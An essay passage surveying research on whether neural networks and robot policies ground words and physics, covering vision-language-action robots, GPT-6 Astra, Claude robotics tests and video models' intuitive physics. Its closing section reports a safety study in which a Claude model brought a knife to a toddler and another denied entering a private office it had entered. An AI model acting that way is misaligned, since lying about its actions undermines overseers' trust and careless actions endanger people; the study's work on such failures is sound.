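Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it a small number of examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, so a network that had learned the law should need only a few examples to predict the others.

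Its answers were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample it was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time, so the test itself was fair.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data: they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully did. Without an accurate representation of positions, it could hardly work out the distances between them.

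Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many past positions each network received. When a network received only the last two, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force from its vectors almost perfectly. With the last hundred, the probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well, and the network predicted the orbits more accurately.

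This result casts some doubt on the idea that better predictors converge. Of two networks that learned about the same orbits, the more accurate one represented less of Newtonian physics. It still represented something real, the ellipse of a planet's orbit, though that isn't what physicists most want to know. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that either network used the information the probes could read.

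Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They took networks trained to predict legal moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves.

### The taxi that lost its place

An earlier experiment seemed to show an even worse failure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns such as north and south-west. The best network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers drew from its routes contained physically impossible streets. When they forced the taxi to make detours, the network's directions became much worse.

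Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same network and found a good map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's vectors when the taxi was there. They then replaced the vector for the taxi's position with that of another intersection near its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn from the new location. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they substituted the vector for a random intersection.

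They traced the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its vector space, so their vectors overlap. Late in a long journey, when the signal for the taxi's position was weak, the signal for another intersection could outweigh it, and the network would give a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On journeys with detours, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%.

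So an absurd map drawn from a network's behaviour doesn't prove that its internal map is absurd, since a person with a perfect street map can still get lost. But this defence works only for the network trained on random journeys. In those trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections. Efficient routes don't cover enough side streets for a network to learn the whole city. Text may have the same limitation, because it describes some parts of the world in great detail and leaves others unstated.

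### How a word becomes linked to a scene

Most of these experiments examine a network after training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked how a network came to connect words with their surroundings during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the two codes for "book" were as different as the codes for "book" and "horse".

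They then tested whether a book in the scene made the network expect the spoken word. For each word they compared its probability after a matching scene with its probability after one that mentioned something else:

gain = log [P(spoken "book" | book in scene) / P(spoken "book" | toy in scene)]

The gain is about 1.4 if the first probability is 0.2 and the second is 0.05, and 0 if the scene makes no difference. It grew steadily during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older kind that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. At first the gain was largest for words whose two codes often appeared close together. It kept growing later in training, but how often the codes appeared close together explained less and less of it.

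The researchers traced the link to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. These heads passed information from the book in the scene to the point where the network was about to predict the next spoken word. When the researchers switched off about seven of them, the network's average error on the spoken word rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads made no difference.

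With the transcripts, the link is between two sets of codes, and Wu, Ma and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols become connected to each other. A Chinese dictionary with a second column of unfamiliar characters would leave a learner with the same problem. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them, and found similar heads that carried information from the part of the picture showing an object to the word for it. This is much closer to what Harnad wanted, because the network has to recognise the object from how it looks. Even so, as with CLIP, training corrects the network only against what people said about the picture.

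## Do robots that carry out instructions understand them?

The networks that linked the word "book" to a photograph of a book only had to predict words, but a robot has to act on them. If the kitchen robot's movements depend on the request "Hand me the red cup", it should hand over the blue bowl when someone asks for that instead and nothing on the table has changed. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested changes like this on robot policies that usually succeeded at more than 90% of tasks. Most of the time, the robot still picked up the same object.

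### How a language model comes to move an arm

In early 2023, Google's PaLM-E model could write a command such as "move the blue block to the left" based on a picture of a table. A second, smaller model turned the command into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google's researchers removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to produce the movements itself. The result was RT-2, which they called a vision-language-action model.

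RT-2 produced the robot's movements as text. Given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, it might output "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The numbers 128, 91 and 241 set where the gripper moved, the next three set its angle, and 217 set how far it opened. The robot moved a few inches and sent back a new image, and RT-2 produced another row of numbers. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

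To teach RT-2 this code, Google had people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. The resulting data didn't include Taylor Swift. But when researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, it did. RT-2 had learned her name and face from the internet, and the robot training had connected that knowledge to the arm's movements. One success with three photographs could be luck, but this is the right kind of test, because the robot can't tell from the scene alone which photograph to choose.

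Newer policies include π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) explains that both join a vision-language model, the "backbone", to a second network, the "action expert". The backbone turns the images and the instruction into vectors, and the action expert uses these to produce a short sequence of movements.

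The action expert learns by repairing spoiled demonstrations. During training, a program mixes a demonstrated sequence of movements *a* with random noise *z*, in proportions that depend on a number *t* between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − t)z + ta

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *a* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions step by step until it has a movement for the robot to carry out.

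Neither system has a part designed specifically to match words to objects. The backbone may have learned to do this from captioned pictures, but the robot training corrects the system only when its movements differ from the demonstrator's.

### Could the robot have managed without the words?

People who record demonstrations often set up a scene and perform one task in it many times. If every scene with an open drawer comes with the instruction to close it, a policy can learn to close drawers without using the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested this by training a policy without the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them.

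They repeated the experiment with LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that many researchers use to compare policies.

| LIBERO tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long tasks, each scene is used for only one task. In the Goal tasks, the same bowls, stove and drawer can appear in different tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, so a policy can't identify the task without the instruction.

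Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory. For an instruction ℓ, an action *a* and a view of the scene *v*,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once you have seen the scene. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction itself is once you have seen the scene. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, because the words never make a difference to what the robot should do.

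These results show that a policy could work without the instructions, but a policy that receives them might still use them. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this with four policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will look as the robot acts. In a typical instruction, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" or the name of another object that was in view and within reach. In the simulated tests, all these objects had also appeared in the training data.

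| Setting | Policy | Went for the object requested | Went for the old object | Completed the task requested | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
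| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

When asked for milk, a real robot running GR00T would usually pick up the ketchup, and do it well. The same movement would have counted as a success under the original instruction.

The policies did respond to language, though. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with sentences built from random words, such as "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully". On the LIBERO Object tasks, π0.5's success rate at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and GR00T's from 98.5% to 52.8%. On the Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do, all four policies' success rates fell from at least 97% to 12% or less. But when the researchers replaced only the names of objects with random nouns, π0.5's success rate on the Object tasks was still 96.6%, so a sentence of roughly the familiar form was enough to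 trigger the familiar movement.

The researchers then trained probes on the vectors that π0.5 and GR00T computed for the instruction, and the probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the vectors came from a sentence containing the word "milk". The result shows that the policy hadn't lost the word, but it doesn't show that the policy had connected "milk" with the carton on the table. In one example, when the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the new name to the picture stayed on the tomato sauce, though they don't claim that this caused the mistake.

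### What do the words do instead?

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what robots do when they get an instruction wrong. They changed the wording or moved the objects in 381 trials with the robot policy π0.5. In 69% of trials, the arm carried out a task from its training or a mixture of such tasks, and in 27% it did what the change required or came close. It moved without clear purpose in only 4%. The researchers concluded that the instruction selects a familiar movement, which the policy then adjusts to what the camera shows.

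In nine trials, researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. The robot arm adjusted for the shift every time, but it reached for the wrong object, the one now roughly where the requested object had been. The policy controlling the arm treated "the ketchup" more as a location than as an object.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the vectors that the action expert receives with vectors from a different task. π0.5's arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 when they left the vectors unchanged. So these vectors help determine where the arm goes. But the substituted vectors contained information from the other task's picture as well as its instruction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

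Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, blame an imbalance in the training data. One demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of images, each paired with its own movement, but usually only one instruction. They trained a policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object, then tested whether it still followed the instruction when they changed or removed the picture. It moved in the requested direction 98% of the time with the usual picture, 63% with no picture, and 35% with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction.

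*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that the same imbalance explains why policies can complete a task without following instructions about how to do it. If a demonstration is labelled only "put the cup on the shelf", nothing in the training connects words to the separate stages of the movement.

Some words in an instruction affect a robot's movements more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the policies π0.5 and GR00T responded strongly when "left" was changed to "right", but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. They measured how far the predicted movements departed from the original demonstration, so their results show that direction words affect the movement, but not that the policies interpret those words correctly.

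### What happens when the robot needs the words?

If policies neglect words because the scene gives the task away, the obvious remedy is to train them in scenes that don't. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a set of simulated tasks for this purpose. They measure how far a scene leaves the task open by its "scene entropy". For a scene with *K* equally common tasks, this is

H = log₂ K

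A scene with one task has an entropy of 0 bits, and a scene with 16 tasks has 4 bits. RoboFollow's scenes average 3.78 bits, and LIBERO's average 0.88.

After training on these scenes, π0.5 depended heavily on language. In the scenes about spatial relations it scored 99.1% with the instructions and 16.0% without them. The researchers then moved the objects, or combined familiar words in new ways. Their "intent score" gives credit for going after the right thing even if the robot fumbles it, so it separates misunderstanding from clumsiness. These are π0.5's scores:

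| What the instructions involve | As in training | Objects moved | New combinations of words | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Colour, size, shape and type of action | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Route and final orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Order, "not" and "if" | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

The column for new combinations shows whether a robot that can handle "the red cup" and "the blue bowl" can also find "the blue cup". On colours, sizes and shapes, π0.5 dropped from a perfect score to about a third. So even a policy that needs the words may link each whole phrase to an action without learning what the individual words contribute.

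A robot can apparently reach for the wrong block even when its backbone can identify the right one, so a better backbone doesn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues asked π0.5's backbone 20 questions about the objects in a scene, their colours and their positions, and it answered three correctly. Qwen3-VL, a stronger vision-language model, answered 19 correctly. But when the researchers built a policy on Qwen3-VL, the policy's intent score was only 6.3% after they moved the objects, far below π0.5's.

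Lian and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, also called LangForce, which rewards a policy for actions that reveal which instruction it received. LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on another set of simulated tasks, but in RoboFollow, a policy trained with it scored only 18.6% on new combinations.

Changing the demonstrations has worked better. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction called for different movements because the objects were in different places. On a real arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes a smaller repair to GR00T N1.7. The researchers retrained only the part that connects the backbone to the action expert, using a few instructions with varied wording.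 The policy could then complete one task when the instruction used synonyms that this training hadn't included. At least some of the failures therefore come from how people train these policies.

### A general-purpose model takes over the arm

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected it to a simulated two-armed robot and tested it on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, without fine-tuning it on robot data for the test. At each turn, Astra received the instruction, three camera images and the current position of the arms. It replied with coordinates for one or both grippers, and ordinary software worked out how to bend the joints to reach them. Astra had to judge distances from the images and had up to 100 turns per task.

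Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials. The best of 40 robot-trained policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%. Language models don't generally do this well. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its trials with the same controls, and DeepSeek-Flash, which had fewer trials, succeeded in 1.92%.

Astra's narrow lead conceals very large differences between tasks.

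| What the task mainly demands | Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting an instruction | Stack blocks as instructed | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Interpreting an instruction | Classify objects as instructed | 30.0% | 0.7% |
| Working out an answer | Arrange the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Working out an answer | Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Precise movement | Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
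| Precise movement | Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Precise movement | Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |

In at least one recorded attempt at a task based on mahjong, Astra picked out the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the task. A robot-trained policy completed it 90% of the time. Astra's advantage wasn't limited to language, though. It scored 60% at pushing a T-shaped block, compared with 0.7% for the robot-trained policy, and that task depends more on spatial judgement than on language.

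### Was it a fair contest?

Unlike the robot-trained policies, Astra received a description of the task and its scoring with each instruction, taken from the benchmark's documentation. For one task, this text included the requirement that the robot identify the object named in the instruction and lift it at least 10 centimetres. The text contained no guidance on how to move, but it may have widened Astra's lead. It can't account for Astra's success by itself, since GPT-5.5 received the same kind of text and nearly always failed.

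The robot-trained policies could also prepare for some tasks better than others. RoboDojo provides no demonstrations of its open-ended tasks, in which the goal depends on an instruction or a picture. Astra succeeded at 31.0% of these and DM0.5 at 2.08%. DM0.5 might learn to do such tasks much better from demonstrations, but people do ask robots to do things that nobody has demonstrated. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Astra carried out a new multi-part instruction and both robot-trained policies in the comparison failed.

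Astra's failures rarely come from choosing the wrong object. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had Astra state the aim of each movement, then classified its failures on 12 benchmarks. Choosing the wrong object, order or category accounted for 0.2% of failed movements. Failed grasps were the most common problem, often because the gripper closed on the edge of an object or just beside it.

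The 0.2% figure probably makes Astra look better at following instructions than it is. The researchers compared each movement with Astra's own stated intention, so they would not have counted a wrong choice if Astra misread a request but carried out that intention. Astra also classified the causes of failure itself, although its classifications matched people's about 81% of the time. Its success at stacking and classifying blocks by instruction is better evidence that the words guide its actions. Asking Astra for the milk in a scene where the usual task is to pick up the ketchup would be a more direct comparison with π0.5, although Astra has no habit of picking up the ketchup that it would need to overcome.

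Astra's skill seems to lie mostly in deciding where the hand should go. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate fell by 23 to 32 percentage points when it had to command the joints directly. If Astra relied on knowing how robot arms move, the drop should have been smaller.

### Spills, collisions and a burnt egg

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real hardware but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. It seemed to them to interpret the tasks more reliably than it carried them out. In simulation, it missed an object on a moving conveyor belt and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

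A month later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported a success rate of 81.9% on RoboDojo. This time Astra could study the training demonstrations beforehand, write itself notes and programs, and take up to ten times as many steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success, because it often detected a mistake and tried again, but an attempt took more than three hours on average. Studying demonstrations doesn't always help. Astra's success had fallen from 22.9% to 17.9% when Zhang and colleagues earlier showed it a single example in images.

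On real robots, without demonstrations, Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. In a simulated flat where time kept passing while it reasoned, it left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes. Instead of turning a tap's handle, it kept pushing it until the sink overflowed. It also watched an egg cook and correctly chose to turn off the burner, but the egg was charred by the time it did.

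The egg burned because Astra made the right decision too slowly, so it isn't evidence that Astra misunderstood the request or the egg. The overflowing sink suggests that Astra didn't understand how the tap worked, though it might still have understood the words "turn off the tap". A person with shaky hands may be unable to insert a plug but still know what "insert the plug" means.

Robot-trained policies are often good at the movements Astra gets wrong, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. On RoboDojo, with the normal number of steps, π0.5 succeeded 6.91% of the time and Astra 15.56%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them, the pair succeeded 25.83% of the time. Adding Astra's notes from demonstrations raised this to 54.17%.

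### Is it the body that gives words meaning?

π0.5 and GR00T have much of what the robot reply asked for. They have cameras and arms, and they learned from examples that paired words with what a robot saw and did. Yet a request for milk usually sent the arm to the ketchup. So a body, even with training that pairs words and movements, isn't enough to make a word guide action towards the thing it names.

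This also complicates Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that some vision-language-action models have states about the world because training kept the states that led to successful actions. When the scene always determines the task, a state that connects the word "milk" with the milk does nothing to reduce the training error, so training would not tend to keep it for making that connection. The same policy may well have states about where the ketchup is, since it needs those to pick up the ketchup.

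Harnad could fairly reply that he never thought a camera and an arm were enough. These policies were trained to copy people and, unlike his castaway with the mushrooms, didn't have to learn the difference between ketchup and milk by trial and error. Their failure is evidence against learning by imitation in scenes with only one task, but it doesn't show whether a robot could ground its words by learning from its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues' retraining gives him some support, because the policy improved when ignoring an object's position led to errors.

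Astra is harder for him to explain. It had already learned its words before the test, and it could often use them to pick out the right block without any robot fine-tuning for the test. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument covered only systems trained on text alone. It also doesn't show that Astra could do the task without a body. About half of its successful attempts in Du and colleagues' study included a failed movement, which Astra could correct only because it could see what had happened and move again.

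But Harnad made a stronger claim, that nobody could finish a symbol system first and then just plug in a camera and arms. Engineers did something close to this with Astra. Harnad could say that "block" became grounded only once Astra could do things with blocks. If so, it became grounded without any change to Astra's weights, which suggests that most of the connection between the word and blocks was already there. He would also have to say whether "block" is grounded for GPT-5.5, which received the same pictures and controls but almost never completed a task. It would be odd if the word meant something to Astra and nothing to GPT-5.5 just because Astra is better at judging where to put a gripper.

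## Do machines understand the objects they see and handle?

A kitchen robot could tell "the red cup" from "the blue bowl" every time and still understand very little about cups. If someone put a cereal box in front of the cup, the robot might act as though the cup no longer existed. It might try to push the cup through the box, or set the cup down with most of its base hanging off the table.

### What is there to know about a cup?

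Even people who have never studied physics expect a cup to behave in certain ways. They expect it to still exist when something hides it, to block other solid things from passing through it, and to fall if nothing holds it up. They also expect it to move along a continuous path, so it can't vanish from the table and turn up on a shelf, and they don't expect it to become a bowl while nobody is looking. Psychologists call these expectations *intuitive physics*, and the expectation that hidden things still exist *object permanence*. Winograd had to write the solidity of blocks into SHRDLU as an axiom. Researchers now want to know whether a network can learn such expectations by watching videos.

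The psychologist James Gibson invented the word *affordance* for what a thing offers an animal, for good or ill. A cup affords drinking, and it affords grasping to anyone whose hand can close around it. A flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but a toddler would have to climb onto it. Affordances depend on the body as well as the object, so a robot with a narrow gripper would find different affordances in a kitchen than a person would.

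Gibson also thought that animals perceive affordances directly, without building an inner model of the object and inferring its uses. Researchers who look for representations inside a robot can use the term "affordance" without accepting this theory. But the concept shows a limit of learning from video. A network without a body might learn that cups fall, but it has no hand, so it is hard to say what a cup affords it.

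### What surprises a baby?

Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, noticed that babies under about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they don't know the toy is still there. But a baby might know the toy is there and still be unable to plan the two movements of lifting the cloth and grabbing it.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published an experiment that required five-month-old babies only to look. First, the babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then the researchers put a box where the rising screen would hide it. The babies looked longer at an impossible event, in which the screen swung all the way over as if the box were gone, than at a possible one, in which the screen stopped when it reached the box.

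The babies had already grown bored with the full swing, so if they had only wanted to see something new, they should have looked longer at the shorter one. Critics have suggested that babies just like to watch a screen move further, but Baillargeon later found no such preference when there was no box. Longer looking is evidence that the two events differ for the baby, but researchers need controls that rule out simpler explanations before they can call it surprise at a broken law of physics.

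### How to measure surprise in a network

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. They used pairs of clips that differ only in whether something impossible happens. In one clip, for example, a ball rolls behind an obstacle and comes out again, and in the other it never reappears. V-JEPA had not trained on any of the test videos.

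V-JEPA divides a video into small patches, each covering two frames, and turns each patch into a vector. It then predicts the vectors for the later frames from the earlier ones, rather than predicting the colour of every pixel. The error for a patch is the average difference between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. If the network predicts (0.2, 0.7) and the actual vector is (0.5, 0.6), the error is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

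Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the surprise score for a pair of clips as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average error over a clip. A positive score counts as a correct answer, because the network predicted the possible clip better.

Suppose the later part of each ball clip has only ten patches, and the ball should reappear in two of them. These errors are invented:

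| | The 2 patches where the ball should reappear | The other 8 patches | All 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible clip | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.212 |
| Possible clip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.220 |
| Surprise score | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.008 |

In the two patches that matter, the network's error was much higher when the ball did not appear. But over the whole picture, its error was slightly lower for the impossible clip, so the usual method would mark its answer wrong. Errors can differ even in patches that look the same in both clips, because the network uses information from the other patches to encode each one.

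Xu and Cai found real cases like this. One pair scored +0.0691 where the violation happened but −0.0169 over the whole picture. Another scored −0.0318 at the violation but +0.0007 overall, so the network got the right answer because of something elsewhere in the picture.

### Have video models learned intuitive physics?

Garrido and colleagues concluded from their tests that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges when a network learns to predict ordinary videos. A harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), suggests this was too optimistic. It used more complex virtual scenes to test models on four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, do not pass through one another, move continuously and keep their properties. Most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

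The gap may be partly due to the videos the networks are trained on. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on video from cameras worn by young children, and it too did poorly on IntPhys 2. Babies also touch, drop and chew things, and the lack of this experience could explain the network's poor result. But most models fail IntPhys 2 whatever videos they were trained on, so this failure can't show whether models need touch, action or just a better way of learning from video.

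Simpler violations of physics are easier to detect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network whose prediction error consistently rose when an object in a simple simulated scene jumped to a random place. This shows that the network predicted objects would stay near where they had been. It is little evidence that the network keeps track of hidden objects, since a network could detect the jump by comparing one frame with the next.

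In November 2026, Xu and Cai published a closer analysis of four V-JEPA networks. Two were small and had learned from video recorded by children's head cameras, and two were larger and had learned from huge collections of ordinary video. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible, then calculated the surprise score at that place and time as well as over the whole picture.

The two scores often disagreed. For one small network at an early stage of training, they gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs:

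| | Right over the whole picture | Wrong over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the violation | 47 | 24 |
| Wrong at the violation | 19 | 60 |

This network was right less than half the time by either method. With further training, its surprise grew stronger in the cases it got right, but its accuracy on these tests stayed near 50%.

Measuring the networks' responses at the violation, rather than over the whole picture, also changed their ranking. On tests of continuous movement, the other small network fell from about 80% over the whole picture to 54% at the violation, so most of its apparent success came from other parts of the picture. One of the larger networks rose from about 68% to 73%, which is better evidence that it expected objects to move continuously. None of the four networks reached 50% on tests of whether a moving object keeps its direction.

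A more basic weakness of the scores is that an event can be hard to predict without being impossible. In one pair, three of the networks made larger errors on the possible clip, at the place where the violation happened. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because an object was moving there only in the possible clip. If so, a low score may reflect the difficulty of predicting movement, and a network could have the right expectation and still fail. The critics of the drawbridge experiment raised a similar worry, that the babies might just like movement.

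### What happened when Claude controlled robots?

A robot also has to keep track of where things are as it moves among them. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics*, using several versions of Anthropic's language model, Claude, and models from other companies. They connected the models to simulated arms, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and let the models control these robots in different ways. The models had no special training for robots.

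| Robot | How the model controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Chose each movement of the hand | Completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks |
| Arm | Supervised a robot-trained policy | Did far better, but worse than the policy alone on familiar tasks |
| Four-legged robot | Set the forces in the joints | Best model kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Four-legged robot | Steered a ready-made walking program | Best overall score was 54 out of 100 |
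| Humanoid | Set the forces or wrote a program | Never got it up from the floor |

In one arm task, a model had to put a plate on a stove. After each movement it received new pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the plate's coordinates. Newer models often reached the right object and sometimes grasped it before failing. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, 5.5%, though it touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the study, was much better at moving an arm but still lacked precision.

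Models had a different problem with the walking tasks. They could complete simple journeys, but they consistently failed when they had to keep track of places over time or plan a long route in advance. In one task, the robot followed coloured markers along a winding path, then had to find its way back after the markers disappeared. In another, it explored an area and answered questions about the layout from memory. The obstacle course came close to testing affordances, because the model had to judge which gaps were wide enough for the robot's body.

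The researchers also tested models on a real four-legged robot, and none could guide it once around a loop of office corridors. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that the robot had turned a corner and walked well into the next corridor. Another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was searching for a table behind the robot when it detected the table's reflection in a glass door. It sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped the robot.

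Harnad imagined a program that forgot that a telephone still exists when nobody is using it. Language models seldom make this mistake in conversation. But a robot can have the information that a table still exists and be unable to locate it after turning three times, and in daily life people mostly need object permanence to keep track of where things are.

### Was it knowledge, perception or the controls?

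A robot that drops a plate may not know that plates break, may misjudge where the plate is, or may be unable to close its gripper properly. Researchers can't tell from the success rate alone which problem caused the drop, so they have to change one thing at a time.

Berman and colleagues gave the models extra help with seeing. The most useful aid on the arm was a cursor that a model could move across the picture to identify the object under it and get its distance. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model presumably knew no more about plates or stoves than before, so it had often failed because it couldn't locate things. Overlays that labelled every object made little difference, which suggests that the models could usually recognise what they saw. But this is weaker evidence, because a map of distances didn't help much either, even though the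 cursor also supplied distances.

A compass reading helped the walking robot most, improving every model's score at every reasoning setting. A camera view of the robot from behind helped only the newest models. So the models' main difficulty was telling which way the robot was facing, and the compass reading gave them that information more effectively than the extra camera view.

The researchers also replaced the pictures of the arm with written descriptions from another model. Older versions of Claude did better with the descriptions, so they had been getting less useful information from the pictures than from the descriptions. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, because they could see things in the pictures that the descriptions left out.

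How the models controlled the robot also mattered. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 could write programs that balanced the four-legged robot about as well as the best versions of Claude could, but they did far worse when they set the joints' forces themselves. Their programs evidently contained a good deal of information about balancing that the models couldn't apply one command at a time. The simulator paused while a model produced each command, so speed doesn't explain the difference.

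*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes how both people and a language model failed to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes to do four programming tasks with the dog that had taken the faster of two human teams, helped by an earlier Claude, about three hours. Its program then steered the dog behind the ball and knocked it roughly towards home, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs also failed, although the same people could gently nudge the ball home with a hand controller. These people understood beach balls, so a program's failure to fetch one is poor evidence that its author doesn't understand them.

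### The knife and the private office

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compared how the five latest Claude models then available to the public acted in six everyday situations, both in written stories and when controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely and honestly when a situation was described in text, but when they had to deal with the same situation through the robot, they often failed to understand what was around it.

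Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, and they warn that the figures don't show how often these failures would happen in real homes or offices.

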